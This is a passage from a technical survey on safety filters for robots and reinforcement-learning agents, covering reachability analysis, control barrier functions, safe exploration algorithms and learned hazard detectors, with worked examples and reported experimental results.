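Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on a full-size electric car in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. Their model describes the car with eight quantities, including speed, steering angle and sideslip, and takes the friction of the road as an extra input. A professional driver had instructions to drive out of a marked corridor. The car reached 20.8 m/s and sideways and lengthwise accelerations of about 1 g, close to the limit of its tyres. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 percent of the time, often reversing the steering near the edge, and kept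 the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session. The result is purely empirical, as a neural network approximated V and Sahin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive in a set of states that the designer wants the system to stay in. Instead of waiting for the boundary, the filter limits how fast h may fall at any moment. It solves a small optimisation problem, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*:

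minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Of the controls that meet the condition, the filter picks the control u closest to u_task, the one the task controller proposed. ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large and prevents it from falling when it reaches zero.

For the ledge robot, a suitable choice is h = 10 − position − speed²/4. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter blocks further acceleration from the 2 m mark. It requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s² at 5 m and the full 2 m/s² at 6 m. The simpler choice h = 10 − position would not work, because it classifies the robot as safe at 9 m and 4 m/s, where even full braking could not stop it before the ledge.

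A system that starts with h ≥ 0 is guaranteed to keep h ≥ 0 if the dynamics are correct and every state in the set has at least one available control that meets the condition. Finding such an h can be as hard as finding the safe set. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by using as its barrier function a Hamilton–Jacobi value, which accounts for future states over a period of time. Sahin and colleagues' filter works in a similar way.

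In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested what an agent learns when it trains with a barrier filter. Simulated robots crossed a room with randomly placed obstacles to reach a goal. Some trained with the filter, some with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, some with both and some with neither. The table gives success rates over 1,000 new rooms.

| Training | With filter in the test | Without filter in the test |
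|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter came to depend on it. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, the agent did worse than one trained with no protection. A developer who trains an agent this way has to keep the filter on after release or also penalise unsafe proposals during training.

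### How the model goes wrong

A filter built on a hazard model does not protect against hazards missing from that model. If a person sits down at the 8 m mark, the filter will let the robot run into them, because the model contains only the ledge. Sahin and colleagues' specification covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could leave the corridor, or the car could roll over, without violating it.

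**Wrong dynamics.** Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², but the model still uses 2 m/s². The robot is 5 m from the start and moving at 4 m/s. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 4 m, which would bring the robot to rest at 9 m, so it classifies the state as safe. The robot actually needs 8 m to stop, and the edge is 5 m away. Even if it brakes at once, it goes over the edge at about 2.4 m/s.

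Sahin and colleagues measured the same kind of error in simulation, with 30 runs for each combination of true and assumed friction. When the two matched, no run left the corridor. When the filter assumed a friction coefficient of 0.92 but the true value was 0.72, 73 percent did. Assuming too little friction was also dangerous. With a true value of 0.92, 40 percent of runs failed when the assumed value was 0.20 too low, against 43 percent when it was 0.20 too high. A filter that assumes a slippery road makes corrections suited to one, and on a road with more grip these can push the car out of the corridor. The ledge robot doesn't have this problem, since braking too early only delays it. Whether a pessimistic model is safe therefore depends on whether the system has an action, like stopping, that is safe under any conditions.

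On the real car, errors of up to 0.12 in the assumed friction caused no failures. Sahin and colleagues did not try the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation, and they drove only on dry pavement.

Small modelling errors are normal even when engineers can measure the machine directly. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that one robot had a mass of 96 kg in its model but 102 kg on a scale.

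A filter can put the boundary in the wrong place when its sensors are wrong, because it looks up the boundary for the state they report. If the ledge robot's speedometer shows 3 m/s when the robot is moving at 4 m/s, the filter places the boundary at 7.75 m instead of 6 m. Delays have a similar effect. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter to keep autonomous robots away from one that a person steers. Between updates, the filter treats the steered robot as standing still at its last observed position. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

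When sensors show only part of the state, a shield must account for every state that fits the observations. Könighofer and colleagues note that planning under these conditions is hard and sometimes undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. Designers can still build cautious shields that block some safe actions along with the unsafe ones.

The number of points at which a program must calculate V grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Only three numbers describe the state of Borquez's car, two for position and one for heading, but the program had to calculate V at 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5 million. With 100 points for each of the eight quantities in Sahin and colleagues' model, the total would be 10 quadrillion. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, identify this growth as the main obstacle to using the method directly.

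Designers can shrink the problem by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. According to Könighofer and colleagues, shields then work for some environments with billions of states. However, Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state individually and handles only small problems. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into parts and computes their shields in parallel. Neural networks can approximate V in more dimensions, but the guarantee then holds only if somebody verifies the network. The same applies to reachability computed inside a learned world model, which a later section covers.

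### Finding the errors, and paying for a margin

An error in the model can be detected before it causes an accident. The clearest sign is a difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. The ledge robot's model predicts that one second of full braking will slow the robot from 4 m/s to 2 m/s, but on the wet floor the speedometer shows 3 m/s. A short braking test near the start would reveal this difference while the robot still had plenty of room.

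The same error can go unnoticed when no safety violations occur. Sahin and colleagues' car never left its corridor under the racing controller, but its measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. Engineers found the difference only by comparing the two sets of limits directly.

The number of interventions is harder to interpret. In the simulations, the filter intervened on 92 percent of steps under the most pessimistic assumption about friction and on 60 percent under the most optimistic. Few interventions can therefore mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the model overestimates friction. On the real car, two consecutive drives with the same setting differed by 23 percentage points, which was large enough to hide any effect of the assumed friction.

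Shields of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe provide a more definite signal. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the shield enters a special state in which it no longer restricts the agent. Reaching that state proves the abstraction is wrong. An operator should log the event and stop the agent, because the agent is now unprotected.

A margin protects against errors up to a chosen size. If the ledge robot always assumes wet-floor braking, it is safe on both floors, but at 4 m/s it loses 4 m of usable space on a dry floor. Its maximum starting speed also drops from 6.3 to 4.5 m/s.

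Caution can reduce performance much less when the uncertainty is small. Sahin and colleagues tried a version of their filter that plans for the worst friction within 10 percent of the assumed value. On tracks it had not trained on, it drove between 0.5 and 8 percent slower than the ordinary version, depending on the road's grip. Könighofer and colleagues tested a drone that the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5 percent. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour around a building. With a threshold of 3 or 5 percent, the drone could fly between the buildings, learned faster and earned a higher reward.

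### When to use a written model

A written model is the right source when people can define the hazard in quantities that sensors measure, the dynamics are well understood and the state has few dimensions. It also helps if the system has a reliable way out of danger. Aircraft ground collision is such a case. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* describes software that pulls an F-16 up before it crashes into terrain. The laboratory credits the software with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision, so that it does not interfere with the pilot.

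For this kind of hazard, the backward calculation also has an advantage over a test drive as a pre-deployment test, because it covers every state in the model rather than only those along the drive's path. The result still needs a check against the real machine.

A written model is a poor choice for hazards that people can recognise but not easily define, such as the spilled sweets. If only one figure is uncertain, such as the braking rate, engineers can start with a cautious value and let the agent widen its safe region as it gathers measurements.

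## Extending a known safe region step by step

One short braking test can correct the ledge robot's model only if the floor has the same grip everywhere. Many hazards vary from place to place, so an agent can use a measurement to judge only nearby states. In that case, the agent can start in a small region known to be safe, measure its safety margin there and infer how much further it can safely go.

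### Certifying the next few metres

A robot crossing a frozen lake needs ice at least 5 cm thick. The ice beneath it is 8 cm thick, so its margin is 3 cm. If the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre, the margin cannot run out within 3 m, and the robot can certify the next 3 m as safe before driving there. It drives to the edge of that stretch and measures again. If the margin there is 2 cm, it certifies another 2 m. But if the thickness can fall by 2 cm per metre, only the first 1.5 m of the initial 3 m stretch were certain to be safe, and the robot may break through the ice in the second half.

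The greatest rate at which the measured quantity can change is its Lipschitz constant, L. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. SafeOpt starts from a "seed" of safe options and adds a new option s if the certified set already contains some s′ for which

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two options, h is the lowest acceptable value of the safety measure, and l(s′) is a pessimistic estimate of that measure at s′. In the lake example, 8 − 1 × 3 = 5, so the point 3 m away just qualifies.

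The estimate has to be pessimistic because measurements contain errors. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the values at neighbouring points agree. After some measurements, the Gaussian process gives every point a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near measured points and grows with distance. The pessimistic estimate is l = μ − √β · σ, and a larger β makes it more cautious. If the ice robot's standard deviation is 0.25 cm and √β is 2, then l is 7.5 cm and the robot certifies only 2.5 m.

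Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt never picks an unsafe option and eventually finds an option close to the best it can reach by such steps. They tested it on synthetic data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. A standard algorithm with the same kind of model but no safety limit did not stay safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a four-rotor drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

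### A safe way back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified option to any other, as a doctor can follow one stimulation pattern with a quite different one. A robot has to travel between states. The ice may be thick enough at a spot that the robot can reach only by crossing thin ice, or at one that it cannot leave again. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added conditions for both cases in an algorithm called SafeMDP. If A is the set of states admitted so far and S is the set of states that pass the inequality above, the new admitted set is

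A_new = S ∩ Reach(A) ∩ Return(S, A)

Reach(A) contains A and the states one action away from it. Return(S, A) contains the states from which the agent can get back to A without leaving S. To check this, the agent must know where its actions lead, and SafeMDP assumes that it does and that only the safety measure is unknown. In each round, the agent looks for admitted states where a good reading would let it certify new ones. It takes the shortest safe route to the one whose safety value is most uncertain and takes a measurement there.

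Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real elevation data for a 120 by 70 m area of Mars. The actual rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° to be cautious. The flat starting area was near a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each algorithm ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action.

| Algorithm | Result |
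|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe action; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without the preference for measurements that enlarge the region | No unsafe action; explored only a small part of the area |
| SafeMDP without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe route to its next target |
| Exploration without the safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope |
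| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe slope after some exploration |

The settings in this rover test were much less cautious than the safety proof requires. The proof sets β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements, δ is the accepted probability of a violation, B limits how irregular the safety function can be and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about it. After 100 measurements with δ = 0.05, even a γ of 1 would put the pessimistic estimate more than 360 standard deviations below the mean. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which puts the estimate about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and certified slopes using only the Gaussian process, without L. If the model is right, the true value at any one point has about an 8 percent chance of lying below this estimate. The 5° of spare slope gave some further protection. The evidence that this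 practical version is safe therefore comes from one run without violations rather than from the theorem.

### Fewer measurements and less computation

SafeMDP explores the whole edge of its known safe region, including parts that have nothing to do with the task. If the ice robot needs to reach a hut on the north shore, measuring the ice to the south wastes time. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which adds safety to an existing algorithm that has none. The algorithm proposes a destination from an optimistic set, which contains every state that could still turn out to be safe. If the destination is already in the pessimistic set, the agent may go there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements relevant to that destination until it can certify it as safe or rule it out.

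In 64 simulated rover trips on 16 maps of Mars, GoOSE needed on average 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first path to the goal, and 38 percent as much computing time per round. An earlier goal-directed method, SEO, also needed far fewer measurements than SafeMDP and travelled much less than GoOSE while exploring. But SEO took five times as much computing time per round as SafeMDP, and it could not guarantee finding a path where one existed. The comparison did not cover safety violations.

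The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements takes eight times as much work. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a radius λ. Adding a measurement then takes the same time however many came before. The error bound for this average is L · λ plus a term for noise. More measurements shrink the noise term but not L · λ, so the method is more cautious than one using a Gaussian process and needs more steps to explore.

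Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, one-sixth of which was too steep. It explored in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while SNO-MDP, a method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and committed one. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for SNO-MDP. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells, and the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful.

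### When the effects of actions are uncertain

SafeMDP, GoOSE and the weighted-average method require knowing where each action leads. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, dropped this requirement. Their algorithm, SEE, starts from a model that lists every next state that might follow each action in each state, and the list must include the true one. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs that the agent can never be forced to leave, because every next state on their lists is harmless and offers another action within the zone.

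SEE first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. The agent tries the actions in that zone and records the state each one leads to, which reduces each of their lists of possible next states to one entry. SEE then uses these results to shorten the lists outside the zone. If similar actions in similar states have similar effects, SEE can rule out next states that would require the effects to change faster than L allows. With shorter lists, more actions are provably safe and the zone grows. The process repeats until neither the zone nor the model changes, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. They also proved that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it narrow down what can happen outside, which requires some form of continuity.

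In three simulated tasks, SEE expanded its zone without any violations. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting zone with the largest one computable from the true dynamics, not with the results of other exploration algorithms.

| Task | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mass along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Keeping a pendulum within limits | 14 | 52% |
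| Steering a unicycle around an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The method works only on small problems so far. It handles a finite list of states and actions, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Even on these problems it only approximates the equilibrium, because nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding every entry that can be removed.

### Starting from a cautious policy

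For a complex machine, it may be easier to supply a cautious policy than a map of safe states. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that developers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data and that already keeps the expected cost of accidents below a limit d. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy take an action only if

cost so far + predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy < d

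SOOPER allows an action only if the cost so far plus the predicted cost stays within a limit. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts. The prediction comes from a learned dynamics model, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and later costs count in full. SOOPER allows an action with a predicted cost of 12, since the total is 22, but not one with a predicted cost of 16, which would bring the total to 26.

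The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid takeovers where it can do better by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data. As the model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks and takeovers become rarer.

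Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. They compared it with SAILR, another safe-exploration algorithm with a backup policy, and with two standard methods that do not guarantee safety during training. All started from the same cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in every task and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the limit throughout all five training runs and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

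SOOPER's guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's, which covers every state the agent visits. SOOPER limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it permits an occasional serious accident, as do the constrained methods tested in Safety Gym.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of limit but handle uncertainty differently. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible dynamics models f₁ to f_M and accepts a policy π only if its expected cost J_c is low enough in all of them:

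J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M

The margin Δ allows for the gap between the real dynamics and the closest of the models. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL never exceeded the limit, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. Vignola and colleagues also trained a real race car, starting from recorded drives, with a limit on the energy it lost in collisions with tyres. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

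The proof behind SBSRL requires enough models that at least one is close to the real dynamics, and that number grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, n. To keep the chance that none is close to 5 percent, it takes about 3 · e^(nk) models, where k depends on the accuracy required and on how far the real dynamics may differ from the initial model. If k is 5, two dimensions require about 66,000 models and ten require more than 10²². Experiments suggest that far fewer are enough in practice. The car's observations had 45 dimensions, and its models were neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

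An agent that keeps learning after release also complicates pre-deployment testing, because the policy that passed the test is not the one running a week later. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, avoid this by freezing the policy before release. They train it in a simulator to travel along the edge of the region where the simulator is reliable, so that it collects data for a later round of training. When rewarded only for being at the edge, the agent stayed in one place, so they added a reward for moving along it. In a simulated navigation task, the agent then followed the edge while still heading for its goal. They defined the unreliable region with a formula, but on a real robot somebody would have to estimate where the simulator is wrong and check that estimate.

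### Where the expansion fails

**Hazards without a warning.** Suppose someone has cut a fishing hole in the lake, and the ice is 8 cm thick right up to the rim. Measurements nearby give no sign of the hole, and no finite L bounds how sharply the thickness drops at the rim. Whether a hazard gives a warning can depend on the sensor. The ledge robot's floor is level up to the ledge, so a sensor that measures the slope under the wheels shows nothing until the robot goes over. A sensor that measures the distance to the edge gives a margin that falls by 1 m for each metre the robot drives towards it. Designers therefore have to find a quantity that gets worse before the failure, and for some hazards there may be none.

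If the assumed smoothness constant L is too low, the agent certifies unsafe states as safe, as on the lake, and if it is too high, the agent may barely explore. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of setting L too high in a task that involved pushing a mass along a line, where the true L was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
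| 2.50 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 16 percent stopped exploration almost completely. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value cannot tell when to stop lowering the estimate, and pressure to get the agent moving makes a dangerously low estimate more likely.

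The steepest change in recorded data gives a rough estimate of L, but the estimate will be too low for the crater if all the recordings come from gentle terrain. For the GoOSE experiments, Turchetta and colleagues fitted their Gaussian process to 1,000 measurements from random places on each map, which they note could come from satellite images. A robot without such an overhead view could not safely collect these measurements.

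The agent can sometimes detect that L is too low. If two accurate readings 1 m apart differ by 1.5 cm, the ice robot's limit of 1 cm per metre is too low. The robot should then stop expanding its safe region and return along ice that has already held its weight. This check works only if the robot takes the second reading before it reaches thin ice.

**Safe regions cut off from the starting point.** If a channel of open water divides the lake, the robot will never certify the far side, however thick the ice is there. SEE would need a new starting point on that side. The same problem can arise with policies. A race car may be able to pass a tyre safely on either side, while every path in between hits the tyre. SBSRL's proof of near-optimal performance covers only policies that can be reached from the starting ones through gradual, safe changes, so a car that starts by passing on the left may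 never find a better route on the right.

SEE can fail if the region it starts from is too small. In the task of pushing a mass along a line, Yang and colleagues normally gave it the exact dynamics for a small area around the resting position. When they reduced that area to the resting position alone, SEE found only 0.04 percent of the largest possible zone. With a radius of one grid step it found 0.44 percent, and with two steps it found the whole zone. The unicycle task didn't require known dynamics for a starting area, because some of the unicycle's states were already far past the obstacle and heading away from it. Where no states are so obviously safe, the starting region has to come from a hazard model or from data. The starting regions for the two race cars came from a simulator and from recordings of earlier drives.

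## Training a detector on labelled hazard data

Recorded drives gave one of those race cars a safe place to start. If recordings also contain dangerous cases and someone labels them, a program can learn to recognise a danger that nobody can write as an equation, such as a bag about to spill. For the ledge robot, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Engineers lay a crash mat below the ledge and record 1,000 runs at various speeds, with many falls among them.
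2. A person or a program marks each recorded moment as safe or unsafe.
3. A training program adjusts a classifier until it gives high danger scores to the unsafe examples and low scores to the safe ones.
4. The engineers choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm, using labelled examples that they kept out of the training.
5. They count misses and false alarms on a further set of runs that includes hazards. A later section works out how many hazards this takes.
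6. They connect the detector to the agent. An alarm can block the proposed action, apply the brakes or, during training, lower the reward.

Engineers often choose the threshold by conformal calibration. They pick an acceptable miss rate δ, rank n held-out hazards by danger score, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) used 598 held-out hazards and a miss rate of 2 percent, which put the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source as those 598, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8 percent.

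This works for any detector, but it limits only the misses, so a poor detector reaches the same miss rate by raising more false alarms. The guarantee no longer holds if the hazards the agent meets differ from those in the calibration set.

### Where the examples come from

Accident logs record hazards that occurred in the conditions where the agent will work. But serious accidents are rare, so a log may contain only a handful. It may also record a crash but not the speeds and positions that led to it.

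Researchers mostly collect failures by causing them on purpose, in tasks where failure does little harm. For the robot arm with the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one, and labelled the images by hand. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, had an arm play Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower, and 90 of their 720 training runs were failures. Failures in a simulator do no physical damage. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, scripted 3,000 runs of a simulated arm that carried a globe past a vase, and 1,286 of them failed. Nobody can collect real examples of a car hitting a pedestrian this way. Developers can instead ask people to label imagined behaviour, or learn from the moments when an overseer intervenes,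 as the next two sections describe.

Expert demonstrations are often easy to get, but they rarely show a failure. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gave an early example of the consequences. In apprenticeship learning, an agent infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and looks for a policy that earns it. Zhou and Li used an 8-by-8 grid in which each move had a 20 percent chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but the 10,000 demonstrations included only runs that avoided unsafe cells.

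The agent learned from these runs that the goal was valuable. But it gave the unsafe cells about the same reward as their neighbours, because the recordings did not distinguish cells the expert avoided from cells the expert had no reason to visit. The learned policy had an 82.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell.

To supply the missing failures, Zhou and Li used a program that checked each candidate policy and, if its risk exceeded a set limit, produced runs that ended in unsafe cells. The agent then looked for a policy close to the expert's runs and far from these counterexamples. With a limit of 20 percent, the policy's risk was 19.0 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, it was 4.2 percent, much lower than the expert's. But the program had to be given the unsafe cells and the effects of every move, so this method requires a hazard model.

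In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied how many recordings an agent needs, and of what kind. Their agent estimates the safe set from runs that reach a goal and runs that break a constraint, then keeps learning as it acts while trying to stay inside that estimate. In one task, the agent had to steer a point around a block using camera images. With fewer than 125 recordings, it never earned any reward. It often failed to reach the goal, and these failures shrank its estimate of the safe set until it hardly left its starting position. Quessy and colleagues reduced the number of recordings needed to 25 by discarding the latest 25 episodes whenever they had earned too little reward, which deliberately biases the agent towards optimism.

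They also compared two sets of 200 recordings, each half successes and half violations. One set came from controllers hand-written for the task, the other from a program that explored by itself and produced more varied behaviour. The agent learned the task faster from the hand-written controllers' recordings, but after 50 further episodes, the agent given the varied recordings had the larger estimated safe set. The comparison covers only one simple task, but it suggests that recordings chosen for good performance can leave an agent badly informed about other kinds of behaviour.

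### From failure labels to the boundary

A detector trained on labels that mark only the ledge robot's falls raises its alarm when the robot is already in the air, because those labels do not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies.

One solution is to label each action by what happens if a fallback takes over straight afterwards. Mootz and colleagues pushed a simulated ball through a maze and labelled a push as a hazard if the ball touched anything during the push or while braking after it. On the ledge, this method would correctly put the change from safe to unsafe at 6 m for a speed of 4 m/s. The method requires running the fallback from every recorded state, which is easy only in a simulator. The labels also depend on the fallback. If the robot could swerve but the fallback only braked, every state from which only a swerve would save the robot would be wrongly labelled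 unsafe.

Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter finds the boundary from labels that mark only the failure. It has three learned parts.

The world model has an encoder and a dynamics model. The encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z, which had 544 numbers for the simulated car in the tests. The dynamics model, f(z, a), predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, a. Training the world model requires recordings of images and actions, but no labels.

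The failure detector ℓ(z) gives a positive score to safe latent states and a negative score to failures. Training minimises

average over safe examples of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) + average over failures of max(0, m + ℓ(z))

An example stops adding to this total once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least the margin m. The formula averages failures and safe examples separately, so a few failures count as much as thousands of safe examples. Otherwise, a detector could do well in training by classifying every example as safe.

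The safety value V(z) comes from the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation in the section on hazard models, with the detector's score as the margin and learned dynamics in place of the engineer's:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

A latent state has too many dimensions for a table of values, so a neural network learns V by trial and error inside the world model. Each attempt starts from a recorded image and follows a sequence of predicted states, called an imagined rollout. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each rollout after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded data. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

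When the robot runs, the filter switches to this policy unless the value of the predicted next latent state is above a small threshold.

In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one run, the safety value marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure detector raised its alarm at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent.

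For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues trained a task policy on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed. The policy learned to lift the bag by its closed end, which looked safe in every recording but spilled the sweets once the bag was open. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent. Sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the filtered runs, though all but one of these lost less than 5 percent of the bag's contents. These figures are rough because there were only 15 runs per condition.

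Calibrating such a filter does not guarantee safety. Agrawal and colleagues note that their threshold guarantees the detection of failures themselves, but the safety value has further errors from its own training. To calibrate the value directly, they would need examples labelled by whether failure was still avoidable. They instead use the failure-detection threshold for the value too and assume that the extra error is small.

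### False alarms when hazards are rare

On the simulated car, where Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the true boundary, their filter missed about 1 percent of the unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 3 percent of the safe ones. The usefulness of such a detector depends on how often hazards occur. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and its detector misses 1 percent of the unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the safe ones.

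| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one in every 102 actions the detector blocks is unsafe. Overall accuracy does not reveal this, since the detector classifies 99 percent of all actions correctly. A detector that allows everything scores even higher, at 99.99 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on unsafe actions and the accuracy on safe ones, is a better measure. It is 99 percent for the detector and 50 percent for one that allows everything.

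Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If the robot brakes briefly each time, it loses 1 percent of its actions. If a person spends a minute checking each alarm, finding the 99 unsafe actions takes 168 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

Detectors that work from images can be much worse than this. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in their maze, where a block's position changed from run to run. In the first, the detector used the latent state of the world model that planned the ball's route. In the second, the safety labels also helped train that world model. The third had a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. The table gives the share of safe actions that each design rejected.

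| Accepted miss rate | Planner's world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

If the separate encoder's rates at the 2 percent level applied to the million actions above, it would block about 161,000 safe actions to catch 98 unsafe ones.

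To find out why the designs differed, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. In each pair, the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With the planner's world model, the detector made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state did not preserve it. When two scenes have practically the same latent state, no threshold can separate them, so a detector can flag the unsafe one only by flagging the safe one too. With the separate encoder, the detector distinguished the scenes in 86 percent of the pairs.

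The average miss rate also hid a higher miss rate for rarer hazards. At the 2 percent level, the detector on the planner's world model missed 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused, because most hazards in the data were collisions with walls. The separate encoder missed 2.9 percent of those caused by the block. Developers therefore need to count misses separately for each kind of hazard, especially rare ones.

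False alarms also kept the ball from reaching some goals. Without a filter, the planner got the ball to 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all runs ended in a collision. The filter on the planner's world model reduced collisions to 4 percent, but the ball reached only 39 percent of the goals. With the separate encoder, the filter kept collisions to 7 percent and the ball still reached 72 percent of the goals.

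### Hazards that the sensors only partly show

A better encoder cannot recover information that the sensors did not record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A colour camera shows some of the melting but not the temperature. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with the colour camera alone, but lifted it every time with an infrared camera as well.

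This was hard to see from ordinary accuracy. A simple classifier that used the colour images to judge whether the wax was too hot had an accuracy of 87 percent, but a balanced accuracy of only 63 percent.

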